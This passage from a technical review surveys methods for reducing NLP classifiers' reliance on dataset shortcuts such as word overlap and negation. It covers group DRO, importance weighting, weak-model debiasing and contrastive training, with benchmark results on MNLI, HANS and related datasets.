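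The method needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time. On MNLI, these labels were easy to produce because a short list of negation words is enough to form the groups. For a shortcut that no word list can detect, someone would have to annotate the data.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on the MNLI test set in percent. The fixed weighting samples all groups equally often.

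| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, until it fits the training data | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, until it fits the training data | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Plain, stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| Fixed weighting, best settings | 81.2 | 64.8 |

Group DRO achieved almost nothing when training ran for long enough, because BERT still fitted nearly every training example, leaving hardly any loss for the group weights to multiply. Stopping group DRO early, while the training loss was still well above zero, raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points over plain training. A much stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large model weights, had a similar effect in image classifiers but gave no improvement for BERT.

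The fixed weighting did slightly worse than plain training, apparently because it gave the smallest group too much weight and the others too little. Group DRO avoids this by raising a group's weight only while its loss is high. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as DRO, but for neural networks there may be no such set. On their two image datasets, the fixed weighting still came within six points of group DRO, and simple group balancing later proved competitive with it.

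### Why weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that the weights stop mattering in long training runs. They trained an image classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to the reverse. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this, because the network could fit the flipped labels too.

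Fine-tuning BERT to detect paraphrases gave the same result, but slowly. With the most extreme weights, the share of test pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. This probably explains why the weights used by Clark and colleagues and by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had a clear effect on HANS, since training stopped long before that effect could fade.

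The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Let z be an example's margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the others. When z is large, the loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)),

so a weight has the same effect as a fixed reduction of the margin. Pair B's weight is 9.5 times pair A's, which amounts to a difference of 2.25 in the margin. This matters while margins are small. But once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all its scores, and as the margins grow, a difference of 2.25 becomes negligible.

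Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the end point of training using a linear classifier and two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Gradient descent on the unweighted loss approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest points. Giving a point a weight of three is the same as including it three times, and the copies do not move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of the effect that also covers non-linear networks.

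The example weights in group DRO change during training, so these results do not cover it directly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended them to changing weights for the squared loss. In a linear model, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. If the model has more parameters than there are training examples, and the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable in this way fits all the labels, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero arrives at that solution. They proved a similar result for very wide networks, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value. Regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to reduce training accuracy substantially, which fits the MNLI results for early stopping. *Contextures*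 (2025) restates the conclusion, holding that reweighted models end up too similar to ordinary ones to improve on them.

These proofs describe what happens in the limit, and none of them covers a pretrained transformer after three passes through its data. In practice, they mean that a weight's effect depends on when training stops, so training for longer amounts to changing the weights.

The effect of product of experts should also fade with long training. The method adds log b to the main model's scores, which for pair B is a fixed handicap of log(0.90/0.05), or 2.9. Wang and colleagues note that such additive corrections have no effect in the long run without regularization or early stopping. The effect of softened targets lasts because they change what a perfect fit is. A main model that fits pair A exactly gives entailment a probability of 0.40, however long it trains.

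Several methods address the fading effect of weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' influence, because it stops the scores from growing without limit, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing examples also worked where weighting failed, because it changes which points the network has to fit. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls like 1/z^α. A weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its effect persists as margins grow. With weights, this loss beat cross-entropy by up to nine points, but they tested it only on images.

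Another option is to use loss weights while training only a part of the network that is too small to fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose these weights when training updates only the last layer and that layer has fewer parameters than there are training examples. It also cites evidence that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, so the problem may have grown since the experiments with BERT.

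## Finding shortcut examples without naming the shortcut, 2020 to 2023

Most of the methods described so far require the developer to know the shortcut. The developer has to decide, for example, that the bias-only model should read only the hypothesis, or that negation words should define the groups. Researchers had identified shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI by 2019, but a developer with a new dataset has no list of known shortcuts. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) proposed using a deliberately weak model to find the affected examples, and several other groups developed similar methods.

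The idea relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features first. Shortcuts are usually simple features, so a model that is very small or has barely trained should have learned the shortcut and little else. The shortcut probably gives the right label for examples this model confidently gets right and the wrong label for those it confidently gets wrong. The model's probabilities can then replace those of the bias-only model in product of experts, reweighting or confidence regularization.

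Pairs A and B both have full word overlap, but A is an entailment and B is neutral. A weak model that has learned only overlap might give entailment a probability of 0.90 on both. The purpose-built bias-only model did the same in the earlier calculations, but the weak model can be trained without anyone knowing that overlap matters.

### What BERT learns first

Utama and colleagues tested the assumption with a planted shortcut. They appended a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. The digit stood for the correct label in 60% to 90% of these examples, depending on the experiment. As they trained BERT, they tested it on two sets, one in which the digit was always right and one in which it was always wrong. Early in training, accuracy rose to nearly 100% on the first set and fell to almost zero on the second.

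But a model stopped this early is too unsure to be useful. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT got 93% right when the digit was right and 5% when it was wrong, but it gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4. If a weak model gives entailment 0.4 and the other labels 0.3 each, reweighting by one minus the correct label's probability gives pair A a weight of 0.6 and pair B a weight of 0.7, so the two count almost equally in training. Three passes over only 2,000 examples made the model much more confident, and it still relied on the digit.

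### Training on a small sample

Utama and colleagues therefore used a second copy of BERT as their weak model and trained it for several passes on a small random sample. They chose the sample size and number of passes to meet two conditions. The model had to get about 60 to 70% of the remaining training examples right, and more than 90% of its predictions needed a probability above 0.9. This took 2,000 examples and three passes for MNLI, and 500 examples and four passes for Quora Question Pairs. Checking these conditions requires only the training data.

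The table compares this weak model with bias-only models built for a known shortcut. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy in percent on MNLI, then HANS. Plain training scored 84.5 and 61.5. The figures for known shortcuts come from the original papers, so small differences mean little.

| Training loss | Known shortcut | Weak model | Weak model, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 83.5 / 69.2 | 81.4 / 68.6 | 82.3 / 69.7 |
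| Product of experts | 82.9 / 67.9 | 80.7 / 68.5 | 81.9 / 66.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.5 / 69.1 | 83.9 / 67.7 | 84.3 / 67.1 |

The weak model improved results on HANS about as much as expert knowledge of the shortcut did, but it lowered MNLI accuracy more. Utama and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the weak model capturing several shortcuts at once, which reduces the influence of more training examples. The weak model's overconfidence probably contributes too. It is right about 65% of the time but nearly always more than 90% confident, so it is badly calibrated by design. Xiong and colleagues later showed that an overconfident bias-only model can push the main model away from correct answers.

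Annealing, in the last column, reduces the drawback by gradually making the weak model's predictions less extreme. At each training step, it raises the weak model's probabilities to a power α and rescales them to sum to one. α falls steadily from 1 to 0.8 during training. By the end, a prediction of 0.90 for entailment has become 0.83, and pair A's weight under reweighting has risen from 0.10 to 0.17. If α falls to zero instead, the last steps are ordinary training. On PAWS, the model then returned to its original reliance on the shortcut.

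On Quora, using the weak model reduced reliance on word overlap far more than using a model designed to target that shortcut. With reweighting and no annealing, the weak model raised the F1 score on the non-paraphrases in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.9, compared with 51.2 for the targeted model. But it also lowered the score on ordinary Quora paraphrases from 87.9 to 75.7, compared with 85.5 for the targeted model.

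There is also some evidence that training without targeting a specific shortcut improves accuracy on other datasets. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models on four other inference datasets without tuning for them. Confidence regularization targeting word overlap raised accuracy on two and lowered it on two. Using a weak model to find the shortcut examples instead raised accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

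To check whether training on so small a sample was reliable, they repeated it ten times with different samples and starting weights. Nine of the models got 79 to 85% right on the MNLI examples that a word-overlap classifier solves, and 56 to 59% on the rest. The gap was similar for hypothesis-only cues. The tenth model learned nothing and stayed at 33%, which a developer would notice at once.

### Using a very small network

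Sanh and colleagues made the weak model small instead of training it briefly. They fine-tuned a BERT with 4 million parameters, instead of the usual 110 million, on all of MNLI, and it reached 67% accuracy. They then froze it and used it in a product of experts.

Sanh and colleagues sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that the small model got wrong with high confidence, to see what it had learned. It wrongly predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, almost all with a negation in the hypothesis, and "entailment" for 51%, most with at least five words in common between the two sentences. The small model had learned the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI without being given them. Words such as "dull" and "boring" also often led it to predict contradiction, which suggests that it had learned cues nobody had listed.

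The small model scored 99.8% on the entailed pairs in HANS and 0.4% on the others. Training the full-size BERT against it raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on entailed pairs and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss recovered about two points on MNLI but reduced the score on non-entailed pairs to 41.4%. On MNLI-hard, which tests for hypothesis cues, the product-of-experts loss alone gave no improvement, and the mixed loss gained less than a point. The small model's errors evidently helped much more against overlap than against negation, even though both were common in those errors.

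Making the weak model larger eventually harmed the main model. With a weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right, but only 3% of the entailed pairs. It got 28% of MNLI right, which is worse than guessing. Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger weak model is confidently right about more examples, so the main model receives smaller updates from them. The main model's results on HANS also look as if it learned the shortcut in reverse. The weak model scored the same examples it had trained on, so it was probably overconfident about them, which would teach the main model to prefer any other answer. Utama and colleagues reduce this risk by having the weak model score examples it has not seen.

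### Training a weak and a strong model together

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) used a weak model that was too capable for the two-stage method. When they trained it first and froze it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes little better than chance, because the weak model had also learned much of the real task. They therefore trained both models at once so that each could learn a different part of the task.

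Let h be the strong model's output, l the weak model's, and π the share of each label in the training data. The combined prediction is

q = softmax(log h + log l + log π),

and the loss on an example is the cross-entropy of q plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy of the weak model's own prediction. Either model could supply a simple cue, but only the weak model earns the extra reduction in loss for doing so. Complicated patterns are left to the strong model because the weak one can't represent them. At test time, the developer discards the weak model.

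Both models could still learn the shortcut under this arrangement. To discourage that, each model ends in a small classifier that is refitted on every batch to predict the label as well as possible from that model's features alone. If both sets of features contain word overlap, the combined prediction counts it twice and becomes overconfident, as in product of experts. The overconfidence raises the loss, so training tends to remove word overlap from one model's features.

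With BERT as the strong model and a network that ignores word order as the weak one, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS and from 75.6% to 77.6% on MNLI-hard, but fell by one point on MNLI. The gain on HANS is about half that of the two previous methods. The refitted classifiers made almost no difference on these tests, since HANS accuracy was 64.3% without them. They helped much more on VQA-CP, the dataset of questions about images, where accuracy was 57.7% with plain training, 59.1% with the method but without the refitted classifiers, and 68.4% with them.

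The method still requires the weak model to have less capacity than the main model. When Clark and colleagues used the same network for both, results were often worse than with ordinary training, and the model meant to be weak sometimes outperformed the main model on in-distribution data. They also tried using BERT's own third or sixth layer as the weak model, but this didn't work either, possibly because even BERT's lower layers are too capable.

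### Repeating the errors of a first run

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used only the weak model's errors and ignored its probabilities. The procedure has three steps.

1. Train a model with plain cross-entropy for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect all the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new model from the start on the full training set, with each of those examples repeated λ times.

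If the first model relies on overlap, it misclassifies pair B but not pair A. MNLI has about eight pairs like A for every one like B, so setting λ to 8 would give the second model about equal numbers of each, and overlap would no longer predict entailment. The first run has to stop early, because a model that fits all its training data makes no errors to collect.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, and with Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020. Learning from Failure trains a biased model and a main model side by side, and weights each example by the biased model's share of their combined loss. If the biased model relied on overlap and the main model were still undecided, pair A would get a weight of 0.09 and pair B would get 0.73. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent.

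| Training | Group labels for training data | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 82.4 / 67.9 | 92.6 / 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 80.8 / 70.2 | 92.5 / 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 78.6 / 72.6 | 91.1 / 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 81.4 / 77.7 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closed nearly all of the gap to group DRO on CivilComments, but only about half of it on MNLI, where it lost almost four points of average accuracy. The CivilComments result may have less to do with the shortcut than it seems, since Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well there as group DRO.

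Rare labels also mattered on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. The first model misclassified many waterbirds photographed on water, which fit the shortcut but have the rarer label. Leaving these out of the repeated examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every repeated example with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. The method apparently works by changing the proportions of the groups, and the choice of examples within each group matters little.

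### Letting a network set the weights

In all these methods except the jointly trained ones, the weak model's view of an example stays the same or follows a fixed schedule. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, argue that the main model may not rely on the same shortcuts as the weak one. They derive the weights from the main model's own losses instead, by training

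min over θ, max over φ, of Σ g(x, y) · L(f(x), y),

where f is the main model with weights θ, and g is a small network with weights φ that assigns a weight to each example. The main model lowers the weighted loss. The small network raises it, which it can do only by giving more weight to the kinds of example on which the main model does badly.

The small network has three layers and receives the label y and an average of the word vectors in x. It can learn that examples with certain words and a certain label tend to have high losses, but it is too simple to memorise each example. Its weights average one over a batch, and Korakakis and Vlachos add one to each weight so that no example is ignored. They first train the main model normally for three passes, so that it learns the shortcut and its losses become informative.

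The method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.6% to 72.8% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.4% to 83.6%. This is the highest HANS score for BERT among the methods in this section, and the loss on MNLI is one of the smallest. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy on Quora fell by 2.9 points. Larger pretrained models also improved. For example, RoBERTa-large gained 4.2 points on HANS and 17.8 on PAWS.

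The added constant may explain why the losses were small. The example weights that Korakakis and Vlachos list range from 1.13 to 3.69, so the largest is about three times the smallest. The simple reweighting rule, by contrast, gives pair B 9.5 times the weight of pair A. Without the constant, accuracy fell to 80.1% on MNLI and 69.9% on HANS.

The listed examples are less convincing as evidence that the network detects shortcuts. The four with low weights, presented as entailments from MNLI, read like sentences from HANS, and two of them aren't entailments. One pairs "The doctors visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctors". Reversing the order of the weights gives stronger evidence, because it lowered accuracy on HANS to 59.6%, below the result of plain training.

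Liu and colleagues had found that updating the selection of examples during training can lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it was 88.6% when they recomputed the errors every 50 passes, but 77.1% when they recomputed them every 10. Korakakis and Vlachos recompute weights for every batch. Their small network may make this workable by giving similar examples similar weights, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same test.

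### Choosing the weak model

These weak models are used on the assumption that low capacity, or little training, isolates the shortcut. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, tested how much capacity a model needs to learn each shortcut. They trained bias-only models of different sizes only on MNLI examples that contain a given shortcut feature, and combined each one with BERT in a product of experts. They measured BERT's accuracy on held-out examples that contain the feature but do not have the label it suggests. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

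| Bias-only model | All hypothesis words in premise | Hypothesis is a stretch of premise | Negation in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 14.4 | 77.2 |
| Logistic regression | 38.9 | 26.5 | 77.7 |
| BERT-tiny | 45.3 | 29.5 | 77.1 |
| BERT-mini | 43.0 | 33.8 | 75.2 |
| BERT-small | 40.7 | 30.7 | 73.3 |
| BERT-medium | 36.8 | 27.1 | 72.4 |
| BERT-base | 37.8 | 29.9 | 60.8 |

For both kinds of overlap, BERT-mini and the even smaller BERT-tiny worked better than logistic regression, the usual choice in earlier work. For negation, logistic regression was nominally the best, but its lead over using no bias-only model was within the variation between runs. A full-size BERT made performance on negation much worse, but on FEVER it was the best bias-only model for cues in the claim. A single weak model of fixed size is therefore unlikely to suit every shortcut in a dataset.

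Even a well-chosen bias-only model can reduce accuracy. Using BERT-tiny lowered accuracy on MNLI from 83.8% to 80.0%, while using logistic regression lowered it by only 0.3 points. Removing a shortcut can also lower the score on a test set that does not contain it. A bias-only model for negation reduced accuracy on HANS from 63.1% to 59.9%. Zhao and colleagues could make these comparisons only because they knew the shortcuts and could build a test for each, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut cannot do.

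### What else makes a weak model fail

A weak model's errors include many examples that have nothing to do with a shortcut. In Just Train Twice, the first model misclassified 67% of the worst group in MNLI's training set, neutral pairs with a negation. But that group made up only 2.2% of the model's errors, compared with 1.0% of the training data. These figures imply that the model misclassified roughly 30% of the training set. Some of the remaining errors are shortcut-conflicting examples from other groups, but many must be pairs that are difficult or mislabeled.

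Repeating mislabelled examples, or giving them high weights, teaches the main model their wrong labels. Korakakis and Vlachos list this as a limitation of their method, because noisy examples also have high losses. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, removed outliers from the training set before repeating the misclassified examples, and matched or exceeded the accuracy of Just Train Twice. Some of the removed examples were annotation errors. However, such a filter can also remove rare examples that conflict with the shortcut, because they can look like outliers.

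Just Train Twice can also fail when the first run leaves too few errors, so the length of that run affects whether the method works at all. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their CivilComments experiments because their BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for the second run to converge. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the figures for the worst group imply an error set of about 11% of the training data.

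A weak model's successes are just as ambiguous, since legitimate features can be easy to learn. In film reviews, "terrible" is both an easy cue and good evidence of a negative review. A weak model would learn it early, and the main model would then get little training on the clearest examples. Clark and colleagues describe a similar case for questions about images. A model needs to know that the answer to a "How many" question is a number, even though this is easy to learn. They let the weak model rule out very unlikely answers at test time to restore this knowledge.

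Some shortcuts may be too complicated for a weak model to learn. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect such shortcuts to do less harm because the main model is also less likely to learn them. This may be true for small classifiers like BERT, but the argument becomes weaker as main models become more capable.

### Tuning still reveals the shortcut

Several of these methods train without naming the shortcut but still use it to choose their settings. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first run and the number of repetitions by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. Both results are below those of plain training with settings chosen for the worst group. Selecting by average accuracy favoured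 longer training and weaker regularization, conditions under which example weights lose their effect.

The labelled validation set can be small, but someone still has to know which groups to label. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed at 86.9% with 119 validation examples but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

Clark and colleagues used data from the same distribution as their challenge sets to choose the weight of 0.2 for the weak model's loss. They used the same weight for every task, which makes it more plausible that it would work on a new task. Utama and colleagues come closest to a method that needs no knowledge of the shortcut, because the conditions they set for their weak model involve only its accuracy and confidence on training data.

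### Tools that name the shortcut first

A developer who knows which feature a model relies on can judge whether it is a shortcut, but a weak model's errors do not identify that feature. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) tried to automatically extract a list of shortcut words from a trained BERT classifier.

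1. They scored each word by attention, which measures how much the vector passed to the classification head draws on that word, and lowered the scores of rare words.
2. They compared the scores on two datasets for the same task. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films.
3. They replaced each remaining word with synonyms. If accuracy dropped, the model probably depended on the particular word instead of its meaning, so they kept the word as a likely shortcut.

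In one case, changing "bread" to "loaf" in a product review switched the prediction from negative to positive. Human annotators judged that 2% of the 50 highest-ranked words for film reviews were shortcuts after the first step, 4% after the second and 32% after the third. For restaurant reviews, the share rose from 18% to 56%. Most of the improvement came from the synonym test, but a person would still have to check the list. The method also needs a second dataset without the same shortcuts, and it can't detect shortcuts based on word overlap because it scores single words.

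UNMASK, the 2026 method by Ravuru and Srivastava, can find word overlap because it describes shortcuts as short pieces of code. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as an expression that is true or false for any text. One expression tests whether more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also occur in the other. UNMASK discards faulty and duplicate expressions and keeps those that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten.

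UNMASK then has a language model edit out each pattern to check whether a classifier uses it. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. For film reviews, the program listed words such as "terrible" and "superb", which strongly predict the label. But removing them while preserving the sentiment moved BERT's prediction by less than one point on average, so BERT didn't depend on those words.

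The confirmed expressions can divide the training data into groups without human labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to weight a product of experts, which raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, they retrained only the classification head on equal numbers of examples from each group, and worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with the same technique and hand-labelled groups. Groups based on single words that had passed the same statistical checks gave 68.2%, so the more complex expressions seem to have helped.

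UNMASK recovered six of the eight identities in CivilComments, missing "male" and "female". Derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect on BERT, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. This editing test shows that the model depends heavily on such words, but a person still has to decide whether it should, because an insult is real evidence that a comment is toxic.

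## Contrastive methods: choosing which examples the model must tell apart, 2020 to 2026

Contrastive methods compare the representations of several examples, whereas product of experts and reweighting compute the loss on each example separately. Training moves an example's vector closer to that of a "positive", an example it should resemble, and further from those of "negatives", examples it should differ from. If the developer chooses these examples well, relying on the shortcut raises the loss instead of lowering it.

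### The contrastive loss

Most contrastive methods use some version of a loss called InfoNCE, which Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, analysed in detail. For one example (the anchor), one positive and several negatives, the loss is

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) ) ].

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the anchor's vector and the positive's, sᵢ is the similarity between the anchor's vector and negative i's, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The fraction works like a softmax probability, so the loss is the cross-entropy for picking the positive out of all the candidates.

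Suppose the temperature is 0.5, and the anchor has a similarity of 0.2 to the positive and 0.8 to a single negative. The two exponentials are e^0.4, or 1.49, and e^1.6, or 4.95. The positive's share of their sum is 0.23, and the loss is 1.46. If the similarities are swapped, the share is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26.

The gradient raises the anchor's similarity to the positive in proportion to one minus the positive's share, and lowers its similarity to each negative in proportion to that negative's share. Negatives that are already similar to the anchor are therefore pushed away most strongly, especially at a low temperature. A negative with a similarity of 0.8 is pushed 1.5 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.6 at a temperature of 0.5, and 148 times as strongly at 0.04.

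The contrastive loss alone doesn't produce a classifier, so developers usually add it to the cross-entropy loss of the classification head, with a constant that balances the two.

### Matching pair B

Whether contrastive learning reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut depends on which examples the loss compares. A positive should have the anchor's label but not its shortcut feature, and a negative should have the same shortcut feature but a different label.

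Pair B, in which the doctor and the lawyer swap roles, can serve as the anchor. It is neutral and has full word overlap. A good positive is another neutral pair with little overlap, such as the premise about the woman selling bamboo sticks with the hypothesis that she does so to support her family. A good negative is pair A, which also has full overlap but is an entailment.

A model that uses only overlap places pair B close to pair A and far from the bamboo pair. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 1.46, and giving overlap more weight would raise it. The model can lower the loss only by using a feature that pair B shares with the bamboo pair but not with pair A. One such feature is that the hypothesis contains a claim the premise neither confirms nor rules out, and in pair B you can tell this only from the word order.

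The opposite choice makes training strengthen the shortcut. If the positive is another neutral pair with full overlap and the negative is an entailment pair with little overlap, a model that uses only overlap already has a low loss.

Choosing examples at random is not much better. Fewer than 1% of MNLI's training pairs have full overlap, so randomly chosen negatives for pair B will rarely share its shortcut. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried random positives and negatives as a baseline in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose only from 61.2% to 63.2%.

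### Counterfactual edits by people

Writing a negative by hand is the most direct way to get one that shares the anchor's shortcut. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs just enough to change the label. Each original and its edited version form a counterfactual pair.

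For example, an editor could change the premise of pair A from "The doctors met the lawyer and the judge" to "The doctors of the lawyer met the judge". The hypothesis, "The doctors met the lawyer", still uses only words from the premise, but it no longer follows. Overlap is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference in label.

Developers can also train on counterfactual pairs without a contrastive loss, by adding the edited examples to the training data and using cross-entropy. Any feature the editor left unchanged then appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label within that pair.

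This cancellation also limits the method, because it affects legitimate features as well as shortcuts. Joshi and He found in 2021 that counterfactual data helps mainly with the features that the editors changed. If most editors turn an entailment into a contradiction by adding "not", the model learns about negation but not about word order, which those edits leave unchanged. It may even become less likely to use word order. The edits therefore have to be varied, but people asked for small changes tend to fall into habits, as did the people who wrote the original hypotheses.

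Human editing is also slow, so later methods had language models rewrite the text, but this can be slow too. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) timed one such method, RAZOR, at more than 600 milliseconds of training time per example, compared with about 11 for ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa.

### Masking words

Masking replaces a word with a blank, which takes much less effort than writing a new text. C2L, a 2022 method by Choi and colleagues, uses masking to make both kinds of comparison. According to *SALAD* (2025), which used C2L as a baseline, the procedure has three steps.

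1. Use the classifier to find the words in a text that most influence its label. C2L treats these as the causal words.
2. Mask causal words to make a negative, and mask unimportant words to make a positive.
3. Train on cross-entropy together with a triplet loss. This loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by a set margin, and grows with the shortfall otherwise.

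In the review "Spielberg's latest is a dull film", masking "dull" should produce a negative example, which the model must tell apart from the original, while masking "latest" should produce a positive example, which the model must treat as similar. The review's vector then has to reflect "dull" but can ignore "latest".

C2L works only if its first step can separate causal words from shortcuts, but a shortcut may also strongly influence the classifier. If the classifier has learned that "Spielberg" signals a positive review, masking that name changes its prediction, just as masking a causal word would. C2L might then treat the name as causal and train the model to represent it more strongly.

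Two newer methods use influential words in the opposite way. Divergence-based regularization, from 2025, masks the words it identifies as shortcuts and adds to the loss the divergence between the model's predicted distributions for the original and masked texts. Suppose the model gives a pair containing "never" a probability of 0.90 for contradiction and 0.05 for each of the other two labels, but gives all three labels one third once "never" is masked. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, is then 0.70. If the probability for contradiction only falls to 0.80, because the model also uses other evidence, the divergence is 0.04. The loss therefore mainly penalizes predictions that depend on a single word. On three language understanding tasks, the method improved accuracy outside the training distribution and reduced accuracy within it only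 slightly.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Their Shortcuts*, apply the same idea to a classifier that is already in use. Their method, Shortcut Guardrail, needs neither the original training data nor a description of the shortcut. It uses gradients to find the tokens that most affect the model's predictions, assuming that many of these tokens are shortcuts if the model is biased. It then adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the frozen model. A contrastive loss trains the adapter to keep representations the same whether or not an individual token is present.

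C2L and Shortcut Guardrail use similar evidence about which words influence the prediction, but C2L pushes a text away from the version without those words, while Shortcut Guardrail pulls the two versions together. C2L's choice is right for "dull" and Shortcut Guardrail's is right for "Spielberg", but a developer can't tell from a word's influence alone whether it is a shortcut.

Li and colleagues report that Shortcut Guardrail improves overall and worst-group accuracy under distribution shift on sentiment, toxicity and NLI tasks, and preserves in-distribution performance. Its accuracy was 74.8% on the worst group of CivilComments and 91.9% on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. On a version of MNLI with an artificial shortcut, however, its accuracy was only 32.3%, about what random guessing among three labels would give. The adapter may have improved on the unmodified model, but it did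 not make that classifier usable.

None of these masking methods deals directly with word overlap. Masking "lawyer" in the hypothesis of pair B reduces the overlap, but it also hides that the doctor and the lawyer have swapped roles.

### Choosing pairs with a weak model

Lyu and colleagues searched the training data for suitable positives and negatives instead of altering texts. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning, uses a very small BERT as a bias-only model, as Sanh and colleagues did.

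1. Train the bias-only model on the whole training set. Collect the examples for which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6.
2. For each anchor, choose as positives the 150 examples in this collection that have the same label and are farthest from the anchor in vector space.
3. Choose as the main negative the example with a different label that is closest to the anchor according to the bias-only model's encoder. Take further negatives from a queue of recent examples.
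4. Repeat the search for negatives in every pass through the data, each time with a version of the bias-only model saved at that stage of its own training.

The third step would match pair B with pair A. The bias-only model's vectors contain little besides shortcut features, so the nearest example with another label should have the same shortcut. The fourth step is included because the strength of each shortcut in BERT's representation changes during training, so the most useful negative may change too.

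The contrastive loss has a weight of 0.1 and cross-entropy has a weight of 0.9. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent when Lyu and colleagues used the same bias-only model for every method. The Scramble test consists of NLI pairs with changed word order.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.2 | 61.2 | 90.6 | 72.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
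| Reweighting | 82.6 | 66.2 | 86.4 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 61.6 |
| Product of experts | 81.6 | 67.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 82.2 | 62.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.2 | 64.9 | 90.6 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 59.7 |
| Debiasing contrastive learning | 84.2 | 68.3 | 90.6 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 63.3 |

The contrastive method has the best score on every challenge set, but it leads product of experts on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric by only about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Its advantage is clearer on in-distribution accuracy, where it lost nothing and product of experts lost between 2.5 and 7 points, probably because the contrastive method keeps shortcut-consistent examples at full weight in the cross-entropy term.

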